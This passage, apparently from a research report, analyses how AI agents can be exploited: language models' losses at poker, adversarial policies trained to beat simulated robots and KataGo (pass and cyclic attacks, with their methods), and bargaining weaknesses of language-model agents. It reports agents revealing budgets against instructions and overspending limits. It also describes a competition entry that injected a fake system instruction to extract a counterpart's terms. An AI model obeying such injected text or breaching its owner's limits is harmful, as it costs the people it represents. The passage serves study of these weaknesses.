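GPT-5.2 finished first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (466 mbb/g). GPT-5 mini finished last, losing 94.9 (949 mbb/g). It would have done better by folding every hand, which would have lost at most 75. Its exploitability is at least 949 mbb/g, because at least one opponent won that much or more from it. GPT-5.2's result gives no such minimum. The nine opponents it beat had not trained to exploit it, and the best response to it might win a great deal.

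A model's average also depends on who else is playing. Grok 4 came third with +27.1 but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. One of those three was GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. Although GPT-5 mini finished well below Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it won 65% of their matches. The competition programs showed the same gap between results and exploitability. Slumbot finished narrowly ahead of Act1 in 2016, but local best response won about 700 mbb/g more from Slumbot than from Act1.

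*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested every model against the same commercial program, which plays close to equilibrium, so the results don't depend on which other models took part. All the language models lost. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands. Grok 4 lost 60 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 30, which reverses their order in Game Arena, although the margins of error are wide.

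Provost and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark misses one of two kinds of mistake. A player can choose an action that loses money even against a perfect opponent, or can choose among reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies. An equilibrium opponent that never adapts profits only from the first kind, which is why an even mix earned nothing from the biased rock-paper-scissors player. A counterparty who studies an agent would look for the second kind. In Leduc, Timbers and colleagues found that a near-equilibrium program beat their flawed learning agent but took only 30% of the available winnings.

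Provost and colleagues suspect that language models make many mistakes of the second kind. The models seem to pick the best action for the cards they hold without considering what they would do with the other hands they could have. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first public cards only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it did. (It also misread its own cards about 2% of the time.) The researchers did not train an opponent to exploit these habits.

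Newer models do better against the same program, especially with help. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) found that GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/g on its own and 57 with advice from a library of rules written by expert players. For Claude Opus 4.7, the loss fell from 170 to 87. The rules are public, so an opponent could study them too, and the matches can't show whether following them made the models easier to predict. In *AI Benchmark Digest*, Doroshenko (2026) recorded that Claude Opus 4.6 entered Game Arena's live leaderboard in second place in March, with +31.9 big blinds per 100 hands.

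Short matches are very weak evidence even of who is the better player. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) had models play Slumbot for 100 hands each. GPT-5 mini, which later came last in Game Arena, won 2,355 mbb/g, while the larger GPT-5 lost 730 mbb/g. In DeepStack's matches with professionals, the raw results had a margin of error of at least 575 mbb/g after 3,000 hands, which implies more than 3,000 mbb/g after 100 hands. *Poker Arena* (2026), which ran 50 tournaments totalling 1,000 hands, found that Claude won the most chips but came fifth of seven on the average of nine measures of skill.

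Luck also makes it hard for a counterparty to tell whether an exploit works. At that level of luck, confirming a gain of 100 mbb/g takes roughly 100,000 hands. Statistical corrections for luck can cut this to about 10,000.

Running local best response on a leading language model would cost far more than playing a match against it. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for GPT-5.4 to play 5,000 hands, or 38 cents each. Local best response requires querying the target about each of up to 1,326 pairs of cards it could hold, for every bet considered. Even with a single bet size, that could cost about $500 per hand, or $5 million for 10,000 hands. The same number of hands against GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model they tested, would cost under $9,000. Both figures are underestimates, because measuring how often a model takes an action requires asking it more than once. Training an opponent may be cheaper,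 at $380,000 for a million ordinary hands against GPT-5.4, but it could fail to find any weakness.

### When a habit is worth money

The Game Arena team published every action the models took, so anyone can look for habits in the records without playing a hand. In the big blind, Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded to 43.8% of raises, the highest rate of any model, while GPT-5.2 folded to only 7.6%. An obvious way to exploit Gemini is to raise with any cards, even worthless ones, when it is in the big blind.

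Before any raise, the pot holds 1.5 big blinds. The player in the small blind has already put in half a big blind, and the smallest legal raise brings that to 2, so it costs another 1.5. Suppose the raiser gives up whenever Gemini doesn't fold. If Gemini folds with probability f, the gain compared with folding is

f × 1.5 − (1 − f) × 1.5

This is positive only if f is above 50%. At 43.8%, the raise loses 0.19 big blinds on average. A larger raise needs more folds. Raising to 3 big blinds risks 2.5 to win 1.5, so the opponent has to fold 62.5% of the time for the raise to break even.

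The raise may still make money, because the raiser can win the hand even when Gemini doesn't fold. To break even, the raiser needs to recover an average of 0.33 big blinds in those hands, about 8% of the 4 big blinds in the pot after a call. Even poor cards win more often than that if both players check to the end. But Gemini sometimes re-raises, and how much the raiser recovers depends on how Gemini plays the later rounds, which can't be inferred from its folding rate. The 43.8% folding rate is also an average over raises of all sizes, and Gemini may fold less often to the smallest one. An equilibrium player folds some hands too, so only the profit beyond what the same raise would earn against equilibrium play counts as exploitation.

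Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think Gemini folds too often. It folds many hands that poker solvers and the other models routinely play, and it lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands overall. But the aggregate figures don't show that any one habit explains a model's result. GPT-5 mini raised from the small blind with 98% of its hands and finished last, while GPT-5.2 raised with 92% and finished first. To test a plan for exploiting Gemini's folding, a counterparty would have to play it against the model. Provost and colleagues paid about 3.5 cents a hand to run Gemini 3 Pro, so 100,000 test hands would cost around $3,500.

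## Opponents trained against a fixed agent in simulated robotics and Go

A counterparty can exploit an agent's habits without first spotting them in its records, by having a learning algorithm play the agent repeatedly and keep whatever wins. Timbers and colleagues did this to measure exploitability. Two other teams used the same idea to attack strong programs that other people had built. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), and Wang and colleagues attacked the Go program KataGo. Both teams call the opponent they trained an adversarial policy. It learns to beat one particular agent through legal moves, and it may play badly against everyone else. Below, "attacker" means an opponent of this kind.

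### Making the target part of the environment

If a game is in state s, the attacker takes action a and the target takes action b, the rules give a next state T(s, a, b). Both teams fixed the target's policy π, as Timbers and colleagues had, which makes b a random draw from that policy:

next state = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

The attacker isn't given π, so it can't calculate a best response. Instead, it uses reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that lead to reward. Gleave and colleagues gave a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so the reward didn't favour playing the way people would.

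The target has to stay fixed while the opponent trains against it, and most deployed agents are fixed. Gleave and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems, such as autonomous vehicles, freeze a validated model so that further training can't introduce new faults.

### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues used four games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a football penalty with a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and one wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest with four-legged bodies. Each robot receives data on its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

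Another team had trained and published the targets, which played older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, the small steps in which the simulation advances. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for about eight hours on four processor cores. This amounted to 20 million timesteps, under 3% of the target's training. They trained five attackers per target from different random starting points and kept the best.

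In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. The attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner fell over too, although the two never touched. In Kick and Defend, the attacking goalkeeper also stayed on the ground and beat the typical kicker more often than the ordinary goalkeepers did.

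The runner's policy turns the opponent's joint positions into its own movements, so an unusual pose can produce a bad movement. To check that this caused the runner's losses to the attacker, the team blinded the runner by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78% against the blinded runner, but the blinded runner won 99% of games against the attacker. The attacker was doing almost nothing to obstruct the runner physically, and its success depended on the runner seeing it.

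To check whether any strange opponent would have the same effect, the team tried opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, but as often as 30% to 50% of the time in Kick and Defend, so the attacker's wins in Kick and Defend are weaker evidence of a targeted exploit.

Sumo was harder for the attackers, because a player that lies down loses at once. In Sumo Humans, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the attacker. Against the other two targets, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, which was worse than ordinary opponents did. The attacker performed poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that attacks are more effective when the attacker controls more of what the target observes. A humanoid's joint positions make up 24 numbers,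 compared with 15 for an ant. Two body types are weak evidence for this explanation, and the attack may also have done worse in Sumo Ants because a four-legged robot is harder to topple.

The team then retrained the runner against the attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%. But a new attacker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had. The new attacker lay down where the runner would trip over it.

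### Training an opponent for KataGo

These robots were not expert players, and a small error can make a humanoid fall. KataGo was a much harder target. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who fills every empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones captures the group and takes it off the board. Players can also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

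KataGo has a neural network that gives each possible next move a probability and estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo then searches likely sequences of moves and uses the network's estimates to compare them. The positions it examines before each move are called visits, and more visits make it play better. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional with no search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human.

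They had gray-box access to KataGo. Their attacker used a much smaller network that started from random values, and it searched before each move with a modified version of the usual method. KataGo's search models the opponent as picking moves the way KataGo does, which makes sense for a program that trains by playing itself. An attacker that searched this way would predict that the target plays like the attacker, and would miss the mistakes it needed to find. So whenever the attacker's search reached the target's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's own network. Each search ran for 600 visits.

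This shortcut predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without searching, but searching sometimes lets KataGo avoid a mistake that its network alone would make. Wang and colleagues also built a more accurate version that runs the target's full search each time the target is due to move. This multiplies the attacker's computation by the target's number of visits, so attacking a target with 4,096 visits takes thousands of times as much computation. They therefore used the shortcut for training and in most matches.

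An untrained attacker that always loses to KataGo has little to learn from, which is probably why the exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained for chess failed. Wang and colleagues started their attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it reached the strongest version, they raised that version's visits in steps, up to 131,072. They also trained the attacker's network on side tasks, such as predicting which player would end up owning each point, so it could learn something even from lost games.

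### The pass attack

The first attacker trained against KataGo won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The attacker claims one corner of the board and lets KataGo take the rest. It scatters a few stones in KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture them, and then passes. KataGo's network predicts an overwhelming win, so KataGo passes too, which ends the game in a win for the attacker.

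This exploit, like the one Timbers and colleagues found in their own Go program, depends on automatic scoring that leaves doomed stones on the board, where human players would remove them. The rules in these matches gave a player an empty area only if no enemy stones bordered it. The attacker therefore scored its whole corner, while neither player scored the empty points in KataGo's much larger area because the attacker's doomed stones were still there.

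In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and its average lead at 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The attacker's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network can learn to judge these positions. KataGo's network had probably encountered very few of them in self-play.

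Training this attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 data-centre chip, 0.13% of what KataGo's training took. But the exploit disappears if KataGo looks ahead even slightly. The limit is about eight visits, according to *Pass attack*, a page of annotated games from FAR AI, the research organisation where much of the team worked. At eight visits, the attacker won 87.8% of games with its more accurate, compute-intensive search and 15% with the less intensive one. By 32 visits, it could no longer exploit KataGo.

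Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing was harmless. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They then trained a new attacker from scratch against the patched version to see whether KataGo had any other weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The second attacker exploits a flaw in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones that form a closed ring. The attacker places a small cluster of stones in an area that KataGo dominates, and KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a ring. The attacker slowly builds a wall around the outside of the ring, then fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it. KataGo loses so many stones at once that it can't recover.

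FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows one such game move by move. By move 9, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. The attacker began its small cluster on move 20 and started the encirclement on move 74. For more than a hundred moves after that, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that even someone who had played for a few months might have found. The attacker closed the last way out on move 189 and went on to win by 83.5 points.

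KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning can swing sharply near the end of a game. In another game, its network's estimate was 91% at move 248, less than 1% at move 250 and more than 99% at move 254. The estimate fell sharply and recovered once more before the attacker captured the ring at move 273.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network overcounts the empty points next to a group that forms a ring. The network needs this count to judge whether a group is safe, and may compute it by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, so the network could count the same points repeatedly and rate the group as far safer than it is. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which changing one stone broke the ring but left the best move and the fate of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two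 positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring causes the error, though it doesn't confirm that the network double counts.

The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the patch. The attacker used 600 visits throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
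| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The attacker's win rate at ten million visits has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points because it is based on only 50 games. KataGo also split its search across 1,024 parallel threads in those games, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. The attacker could also have done better. It lost nine games against a million visits, and in five of them it made a mistake after reaching a winning position. When the team replayed those five positions with a more accurate search, the attacker found the right move in all of them.

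More searching helps KataGo, but the attacker learned to compensate. When KataGo used 1,600 visits per move, it made its fatal mistake an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. With ten million visits, the average was 8.4, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger. The team also took five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. Given a billion visits to choose a move, KataGo chose a losing one every time.

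This attacker took far more computation to train than the first. It used 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on one chip, which is just under 14% of a conservative estimate of KataGo's training. But a version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 4.7% won about 65%.

The attacker takes large risks to get these wins. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists ten sample games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight of them, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. If it fails to capture the ring, it has given away most of the board for nothing. Losing by 200 points in Go is no worse than losing by one, but a counterparty that tried something similar in a market would lose more money the worse it failed.

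### Other Go programs and human players

Wang and colleagues next matched the attacker against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The attacker's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so it kept predicting moves they didn't play. The best human players almost never beat these programs, so even a few wins are strong evidence that the programs share KataGo's flaw. The transferred attack would not be profitable at even stakes, because it loses more than nine games in ten.

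Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, did much better after studying records of the attacker's games and learning to set up the ring himself, with no computer help during play. He was one level below the top amateur ranking, as the American Go E-Journal reported in *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (2023). He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. FAR AI's *Human games* adds that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a customised KataGo unconnected with the team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would expect to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and two that the team had not attacked, FineArt and Sai.

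Pelrine's results suggest that the idea behind the attack transfers well, but that the trained attacker is poor at applying it to other opponents. The attacker had learned to steer one network's replies, and what it learned didn't carry over reliably even between versions of KataGo. For example, as the pass attacker trained against the newest version, its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%. A human who understands why the ring is vulnerable can adapt when the opponent makes an unexpected move.

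The attackers are also very weak players in general. Tony Wang, the study's lead author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass attacker by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team put the cyclic attacker on the public server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank typical of novices. It was handicapped because it still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, though the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have changed much. The results are non-transitive, since the attackers can beat KataGo but lose to novices whom KataGo would beat, which shows that exploiting a program is different from being skilled at Go. An attacker therefore benefits only if it knows which program it is facing.

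### Access to a copy and the scoring rules

Gray-box access is a strong assumption. The cyclic attacker trained on about a million games, which would take 115 years against a live opponent at one game an hour. It also queried KataGo's network throughout its search, which an ordinary opponent cannot do. The assumption is realistic for KataGo, because anyone can download the program, but it may not be for an agent whose owner keeps it private. An attacker could instead learn to imitate such an agent from its moves alone. Bui and colleagues did this with simulated robots, but it took tens of millions of timesteps, and Wang and colleagues expect that Go would take more.

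The cyclic attack undercuts much of this objection, because a copy was needed only to find the flaw, not to exploit it. Pelrine beat a program on the public server without access to its inner workings. But he relied on records from an attacker trained against a copy of a similar program, and he might never have found the method without them. KataGo had been public since 2019 and was used by many enthusiasts and professionals, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. So a private agent gets some protection from being hard to study, but loses most of it if it shares a flaw with a program that anyone can run.

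The scoring rules raise a more serious objection to the pass attack. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several commenters argued that KataGo had really won those games. It would have won under the rules people use, and one commenter credited it with playing as its human users would want. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under the rules used in the matches. Those rules were the most common set in its training, the network receives the rules as an input, and the team had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. Another commenter accepted most of this but thought such positions might be too rare in training for the network to learn about them, and pointed out that hardly anyone runs KataGo with so few visits.

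The researcher's reply shows that the pass attack exploits a real error in the network, but not that the error matters, since it appears only under automatic scoring and at settings that few people use. A similar technicality could matter in commerce, though. If a contract or a trading platform applies its rules literally, an agent that has learned only how people usually settle such matters could lose money.

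The cyclic attack doesn't depend on the scoring rules. It wins by capturing stones, which come off the board under any rules, and its margins are usually far too large for a different scoring convention to reverse the result. Pelrine also won under normal conditions on the public server. The patch can't be responsible either, because the attacker won slightly more often against KataGo without it (97.3%) than with it (95.7%). However, the patch can force KataGo to play a damaging move when it should pass, and another attacker learned to exploit this.

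Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and neither team tested a game in which both sides can gain. Both teams' results also depend on a target that doesn't change. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions from the cyclic attack to its training, and the original attacker won less and less often. However, FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes new attacks that beat the December 2023 version.

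## The bargaining habits of language-model agents

In a negotiation, unlike in Go, a habit can cost an agent money without anyone else gaining, as delay did in Liang and Xu's experiments. Other habits do harm only when an opponent exploits them, as when a buyer that reveals its budget to anyone who asks meets a seller that asks and then raises the price to match. Most research on how language models bargain shows at best that a habit costs an agent money, because the agents on both sides bargain as they normally would. To show that an opponent can profit from a habit, researchers have to change the opponent's behaviour and check whether it earns more.

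### Conceding too much

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared how language models and people negotiated the same house sale, with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000, the seller would accept as little as $225,000, and neither knew the other's limit. The team took the human results from an earlier experiment and ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, with the same model playing both sides. People settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. The other two models settled at $226,300 and $228,500.

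To describe how each side conceded, the team fitted a curve to its offers:

offer in turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The tanh function is S-shaped, so the curve can describe an agent that holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. The parameter a sets how fast the agent concedes, b is half the total movement in its offers, c sets when it concedes, and d is the midpoint of its offers.

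Shah and colleagues report that the model buyers opened at $225,000, the seller's limit, while human buyers opened at about $230,500. These figures appear to be fitted values of d and are probably not literal first offers, because the figure for human sellers is only $229,500. A buyer who opened above the seller's first price would have had a deal at once, but these negotiations took more than five turns. Low offers helped the model buyers, and the sellers lost by conceding all the way to their limit.

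The team also measured rigidity, the share of a negotiation that falls outside the burst of rapid concessions. With T turns,

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

A score near 1 means that an agent makes its concessions in one short burst, and a score near 0 that it concedes steadily throughout. Human buyers scored 0.64, and the model buyers scored between 0.008 and 0.39. Steady concessions are easier to predict, but they didn't hurt these buyers. GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest score and got the best possible price. Conceding in a burst didn't help the sellers. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than human sellers (0.74 against 0.72) and still sold at the lowest price it could accept.

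Further tests varied each side's time pressure and its alternatives to a deal, which should change their bargaining power. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's was always between $233,800 and $235,000. Removing the description of the house and nearby sales had a larger effect on GPT-4.1-mini, whose price fell from at least $230,000 to $225,000 in every scenario. Yet the same model had also settled at $225,000 in the main experiment, where the house was described. A counterparty would need to know the prompt to rely on a habit that varies this much with it.

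Newer models seem to be more consistent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced TERMS-Bench in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, in which 13 agents each bargained 1,800 times with a simulated counterpart. The simulator draws the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) and hides them from the agent. All the agents faced the same counterparts, so differences in the results come from the agents. The researchers sorted the agents into five styles, from those that open with an ambitious price and hold it to those that readily accept the other side's proposals. No agent changed style across six kinds of counterpart. An opponent could therefore learn an agent's style in one negotiation and expect it in the next, at least under the same prompt.

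Conceding quickly sometimes works better than conceding slowly. Zhang and colleagues also tested three simple programs that move a fixed fraction of the way towards their reservation price with each offer. The program that moved 30% of the way captured 38.7% of the available surplus, and the one that moved 1% captured 27.3%. Most language models did far better than either, with Claude Opus 4.6 capturing 69.4% and GPT-5.5 60.6%.

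An agent in the stronger position can also give away too much by settling for a more even split than it needs to. In the supply-chain game that Liang and Xu used, a deal loses value with every round of delay, and the side that loses less by waiting should get more. Model buyers got 40.2% of the surplus when equilibrium play would have given them about 13%, and 70.9% when it would have given them about 91%. A counterparty in a weak position benefits from this without knowing anything about the agent.

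### Anchoring on the first number

Anchoring means letting the first number mentioned pull later judgements towards it. In human negotiations, opening offers predict final prices, according to a 2001 result cited in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in models bargaining with copies of themselves. Across 100 negotiations per model, the correlation between the opening and final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

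A correlation between opening offers and final prices doesn't prove that the opening number influenced the buyer. A seller determined to hold out for a high price will open high and finish high. Liang and Xu report a correlation of 0.91 between the quantities in opening and final offers when the buyer went first, but buyers who expect strong demand both ask for and end up with larger orders.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested whether a high opening price helps the seller. They simulated sales of 161 second-hand items with four models, running 322 negotiations per model in each condition. All four models earned more as sellers when told to begin above their target price. If the seller's target is $100 and the buyer's is $80, the average results for GPT-4o correspond to a final price of about $94.50 without the instruction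 and $99.70 with it. For Llama 3, the price rises from about $88 to $97.

Warning the buyer about the tactic recovered only part of the loss, from 16% of it for GPT-4o to 49% for Qwen2.5. The results are good evidence that a counterparty can profit from how these models respond to opening offers, because only the instruction to the seller changed. They don't establish that the buyers' judgement was biased, because a buyer that simply met the seller halfway would also pay more when the seller started higher.

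These models date from 2024. Takenami and colleagues found that two early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were less susceptible. The high correlations that Ríos and colleagues found in later models suggest that the problem persisted. However, their experiment didn't vary the opening price independently, so it can't show how much a seller would gain by raising that price.

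Model sellers also anchor themselves. Ríos and colleagues gave sellers costs between 20 and 40 units, and many opened at 50 whatever their cost. Every buyer valued the item at 60 or more, so a seller who opened at 50 gave up at least 10 units before the buyer replied. But a standard opening price hides the seller's cost, which a buyer could otherwise estimate from the first offer.

It is less clear whether a counterparty gains by naming the first price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), simulated buyers paid less for a camera on average when they made the first offer than when the seller did. Liang and Xu found almost no difference, with buyers getting 54.1% of the surplus when they went first and 52.8% when they went second. In their game both sides know the seller's production cost, which may make the opening offer less influential.

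### Revealing the reservation price

Some agents disclose their limits outright. Shah and colleagues found that three of their four model sellers often revealed their reservation price early in the conversation, against instructions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found the same weakness in buyers. They had nine models buy from and sell to one another, using 50 real products and five budgets per product. They told the buyer to get the lowest price and not to reveal its budget unless necessary. When the budget was 20% above the list price, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the list price.

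In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues read, the trouble often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer told it, the seller raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer accepted. No one had instructed the sellers to do this, so ordinary models can find the tactic themselves. The researchers describe a sample of conversations but don't compare prices with and without the question, so the evidence doesn't show how much a seller would gain by always asking.

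Agents also hint at private information. In the simulated group negotiations of *MAGPIE* (2025), each agent had private information that was not labelled as sensitive. A second language model judged that GPT-4 fully disclosed 11.0% of these items and partly disclosed another 48.8%.

Even an agent that never mentions its limit can reveal it through its offers. Suppose a buyer moves 30% of the way towards its reservation price each time, like one of the simple programs in TERMS-Bench, and offers $100, then $115, then $125.50. Its raises are $15 and $10.50, so each raise is 70% of the one before. If the pattern continues, the offers approach

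100 + 15 / (1 − 0.7) = 150

The seller has learned from three offers that the buyer's limit is $150. Language models don't follow such a neat rule, so a real estimate would be rougher. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists other clues, such as response times and the number of rounds, that a counterparty could combine with the size of concessions. The paper considers only an observer who watches the offers. A counterparty who chose its own offers to provoke revealing replies might learn more.

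The most direct attack on a private limit came from an international competition that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. The 253 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini and could test them on that model before submitting, which is close to the gray-box access that the Go attackers had. One entry, Inject+Voss, sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the message asked for three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that the sender wouldn't see the answers. Inject+Voss then held out for the terms that the counterpart had revealed.

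The entry was one of the best at claiming value for itself, so its designer profited from knowing how the model behaves. But the weakness it exploited was the model's readiness to follow instructions, and a person would probably have recognised the trick. The entry also ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. That would be a larger handicap among parties who deal with each other repeatedly, but each pair of agents in this competition met only for single negotiations.

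*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that language models often fail to exploit a reservation price they know. Similarly, sellers in the experiments by Cosentino and colleagues got no benefit from knowing the buyer's priorities. An agent that discloses its budget may therefore do well against today's ordinary model sellers but badly against a simple program that always asks for the whole budget.

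### Preferring a deal to a profit

Some agents accept terms their owners have ruled out. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 0.4% and 1.8%. The buyer agents overspent only when the budget was below the list price.

Buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller than those of buyers with the lowest budgets. Part of that gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price needs a discount to stay within it. Still, the gap suggests that an owner who gives an agent a high spending limit may pay more, even if the agent never reveals it to the seller.

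Agents may accept bad deals because they miscalculate, not only because they prefer agreement. Liang and Xu found that two models without reasoning ability accounted for nearly all the loss-making contracts in their experiment. Such contracts resulted from 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model in the same weakest tier. Most of the losses fell on buyers, who had to estimate revenue from uncertain demand, whereas sellers only had to check that the payment covered their costs. This suggests that the agents often got the arithmetic wrong, though Liang and Xu acknowledge that some may have failed to follow the instruction to reject losses.

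The newer models in TERMS-Bench hardly ever agreed to a deal when no price suited both sides. Twelve of the 13 agents never did, and the other did so in 0.17% of cases. Some agents have the opposite fault and fail to finish deals, so the counterparty makes no money from them. GPT-4o-mini closed only 52.2% of the TERMS-Bench deals that could have benefited both sides, and Zhu and colleagues describe buyers that kept haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had stated its lowest price.

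The negotiation competition shows that agents will also walk away from someone who pushes too hard. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2025 paper covers more than 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. They had a language model rate how warm each entry's instructions were, meaning how friendly, sympathetic and attentive to the other side's needs. Warmer agents reached more deals and earned more in the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different terms. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warmer agents earned less and more dominant ones earned more.

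An entry called The Art of the Deal was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another entry, Therapist 2.0, did better with instructions to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the best possible terms. An agent can therefore use warmth to extract value from another, and one that seems agreeable isn't necessarily easy to exploit.

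These comparisons don't isolate the effect of warmth, because each participant chose a whole set of instructions and warmer entries may have been better in other ways. The advantage may also be smaller with newer models, because warmth helped mainly by preventing breakdowns, and most models in TERMS-Bench already closed more than 97% of possible deals. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

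### Misreading the other side's messages

In TERMS-Bench, the simulator chooses each price before writing the accompanying message, so the wording never changes the offer. Some versions of the counterpart send messages that reflect their real stance, and others reveal little. All 13 agents captured less surplus when the messages were informative, although the extra information should have helped them or at worst made no difference. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and for nine agents it was too large to attribute to chance.

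Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages lead agents to concede too much and that pressure makes their play brittle. After ten rounds of talks, the leading models' estimates of their counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance were about as inaccurate as at the start, or worse.

This experiment doesn't establish that a counterparty could get a better price by choosing its words carefully, because the messages came from a simulator that wasn't trying to mislead anyone. One version did combine pressuring messages with hard bargaining, and most agents earned least against it, but the hard bargaining alone could explain that. The effect also depends on what else the agent knows. When the researchers switched to real Amazon products with known price histories, the loss from informative messages shrank for all 11 models they retested, by a median of 4 percentage points, so the other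 side's tone may do little harm to an agent that has a reliable market price to go by.

### Does it help to know which model is across the table?

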